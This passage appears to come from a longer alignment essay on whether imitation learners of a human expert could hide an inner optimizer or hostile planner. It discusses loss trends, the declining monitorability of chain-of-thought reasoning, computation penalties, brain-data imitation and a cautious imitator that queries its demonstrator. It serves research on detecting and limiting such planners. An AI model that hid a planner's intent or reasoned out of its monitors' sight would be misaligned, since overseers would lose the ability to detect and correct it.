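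A designer can look for signs that a network has an optimizer of its own by comparing how well it solves problems in two tasks. In one, the network continues the work of an expert who is solving a hard problem. In the other, it predicts a text that is hard to predict without solving a problem the author never mentions. The researcher observed that the language models of the time solved problems much better when they imitated a solver, so their optimization seemed to result from imitation. Each stronger model that shows the same pattern is slight evidence that any change will come later.

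Someone else found the distinction confusing, since a network that imitates an optimizer is still an optimizer. They preferred to ask how a network behaves in new situations. But the distinction does answer the common worry that superhuman work must involve an inner optimizer. A fast imitation of an ordinary person can do superhuman work, and so can an imitation of a person with a lot of help. The lawyer with a century to think is an example, if the predictor really copies the lawyer's thinking.

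### Better prediction and less visible reasoning

Recent measurements of how quickly prediction is improving use *pretraining loss*. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes this as a measure of how well a model can compress text before reinforcement learning starts. It suits the question about predictors because it leaves out the effects of that later training.

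OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models, using code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation nonprofit METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token grew by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

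The faster pace may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. The gains from two years of ordinary research, and from computing power that OpenAI hadn't yet been able to use, would then have arrived at once. gw doesn't insist on this mundane explanation but treats it as the default.

Predictors are getting better, which makes Yudkowsky's point about superhuman prediction more relevant in practice. But we can't tell from a network's loss whether it contains an inner optimizer, because a faithful copy of the lawyer and a hostile planner that predicts the lawyer equally well have the same loss.

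A designer could look for the planner in the reasoning that a model writes down. This could be harder if the model reasons well without writing any steps, or can control what its written steps show. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied both abilities in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*. They found that lower loss and some changes in network design improve unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control over written reasoning. They call their measures of both abilities imperfect, but expect models' written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. draganover collects further evidence that models with lower loss are consistently better at unwritten reasoning, and wants every leading developer to publish this relationship for its own models.

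Even an honest predictor of the lawyer needs unwritten reasoning, because the lawyer doesn't write down most of their thoughts, so such reasoning isn't a sign of a hostile planner. But as predictors improve, a designer who reads only their written steps sees a smaller share of what they do, and a planner would leave fewer traces in those steps.

### Limits on size and computation

A planner that waits for an opportunity to act uses computation that predicting the lawyer doesn't require. A designer could therefore look for the smallest network that predicts the lawyer well, or penalize networks for using more computation than they need. Christiano has proposed a version of this idea based on the smallest circuit that does a given job, but it covers only inputs of a fixed size.

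Researchers disagreed about whether limiting computation would help keep the predictor from containing its own optimizer. One pointed out that simple learning methods, such as the one used to train neural networks, tend to need a lot of computation, so selecting for speed as well as simplicity would make a network less likely to contain a learner of its own. Another replied that ordinary training hardly rewards speed. It favors networks that depend on fewer parameters, and a slow method that fits in the network can do as well as a fast one.

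The penalty would also have to be very sensitive. Suppose that imitating the lawyer takes 10^15 operations per second and the planner needs another 10^12. Removing the planner then saves only about 0.1% of the computation, and a penalty strong enough to remove it would probably also remove useful parts of the lawyer imitation. One of the researchers had this worry about extreme penalties. Such penalties could also make the network perform worse in new situations.

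When the demonstrator deliberates for a long time, a limit on computation can even favor the wrong network. At 10^15 operations per second, fully simulating the lawyer's century of thought takes about 3 × 10^24 operations. Under a lower limit, the network has to predict the result without simulating the whole century, and a clever general reasoner is good at that. Simulating a one-day sitting takes only about 10^20 operations, so a limit high enough to allow it can still exclude many other computations.

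### Data from the lawyer's brain

Wyeth proposes making prediction easier so that there is no reason for a clever predictor. A designer would record both the lawyer's brain activity and actions, and give them to the network. In the example with 33 coin flips, suppose the network can read 30 of them from the brain data. Only eight combinations remain, and the network can check them all in eight seconds. With better data, the lawyer comes closer to being deterministic, so a superhuman guesser has less advantage over a plain simulation.

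Data from the moment of decision would make the task too easy, because the network could read off what the lawyer had just chosen. The designer should therefore provide older and older data as training goes on, so that the network has to work out more of the lawyer's thinking itself. Wyeth also insists on training the network from scratch instead of starting with a large language model, because a network trained from scratch probably won't be much smarter than the lawyer if the precautions fail.

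The main obstacle is that the lawyer also responds to events in the outside world. If the miller phones during the recording, the network has to predict the miller too, which takes the kind of general reasoning that the brain data were meant to make unnecessary. Wyeth says the designer would need a very carefully constructed environment and is unsure how hard this is. Recording the lawyer in a quiet room with a stack of papers would help, but it wouldn't show how the lawyer deals with people like the miller.

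If the method works, the network becomes something close to an emulation, which the designer can run for longer or faster. Wyeth is confident that a typical emulation would care at least a little about the person it came from, except one that runs 10,000 times faster than everything else until it goes insane. An emulation would also tend to drift away from the original over time unless it kept studying the original. So brain data might solve the problem of the inner optimizer for the lawyer's first day, but the rest of the 100 years would depend on the lawyer's own stability.

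Wyeth also expects pure imitation to need far more computing power than the usual methods for the same ability. A commenter in *Just Imitate Humans?* feared that dangerous AI would arrive before safe imitation, because a system needs only a rough model of people to do great damage but an accurate one to copy them safely. The defender of imitation answered that taking over the world would also require a good model of how people think, especially of how they notice deception.

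### Asking the lawyer

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) introduced the cautious predictor that gives each action its lowest plausible probability and otherwise asks the lawyer. The predictor ranks explanations of the lawyer by weight, which depends on how well they fit the records and how simple they are. It counts an explanation as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the total weight of that explanation and all those ranked above it.

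This deals with inner optimizers without having to find them. Suppose one of the explanations the imitator keeps contains a hostile planner and assigns probability 1 to the next contract ruining the miller. As long as the correct explanation is also in the set, the imitator gives the ruinous contract no more probability than the real lawyer would. The planner can only make the imitator ask more often.

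For a single contract, the resulting limit is very good. Let θ be the chance that the imitator asks for help. When it acts alone, its total probability of a harmful contract is at most h, and when it asks, the lawyer writes a harmful one with probability h. Its harm rate is therefore at most

h + θh ≤ 2h.

The limit weakens quickly over a sequence of decisions because each decision can multiply the probability of a harmful sequence by 1 + θ. If the imitator makes one decision a day for 36,500 days and asks 1% of the time, the factor is more than 10^157, so the calculation provides no guarantee.

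Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove general results for sequences of any length. The chance that the imitator ever drops the correct explanation is at most α/w, where w is that explanation's starting weight. The imitator queries the demonstrator less and less often over time, and events that would be extremely unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator.

They also simulated a travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator considered 531,441 explanations of the agent's choices, with α set at 10^-14. Over 32,768 steps, of which about 12,300 called for a recommendation, it asked the agent 487 times on average, or for about 4% of the recommendations. A client would quit after clear signs that someone was choosing the restaurants wrongly, but none did in any of the 20 runs.

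The imitator did much better than the theory guarantees. If all the explanations start with equal weight, the chance of ever dropping the right one is only about 5 in a billion. But the theorem about asking limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking to about 2 × 10^50, and that sum can't exceed 32,768 over 32,768 steps anyway. The limit on unlikely events is just as loose, because over the whole simulation it constrains only events whose probability under the real agent has more than 10^19 zeros after the decimal point.

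The method also needs a correct explanation on its list. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit that this is often unrealistic when imitating a person, but they hope a close approximation would do. The method requires α to be well below the correct explanation's starting weight, which nobody knows. If a designer replaced the list with several trained networks, and the same training gave them all similar inner optimizers, they might all agree on the ruinous contract, and the imitator would have no reason to ask.

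A real lawyer can answer the imitator's queries at any point in a chain or tree of sittings, but not in an imagined century. If the designer also treats everything the lawyer hands over that day as one action, the harm rate for each sitting is at most twice that of a real lawyer given the same notes.

The five-level tree has 111,111 sittings, so an imitator that asks the lawyer in 4% of them needs about 4,400 real days of the lawyer's time, or 12 years. If further learning lowers the rate to one in a thousand, a tree takes 111 days. Many of those days would go to the strangest messages in the tree, because explanations of the lawyer conflict on those. The imitator would probably also send the lawyer the rare but vital questions that Christiano's training sessions for considered judgment could miss.
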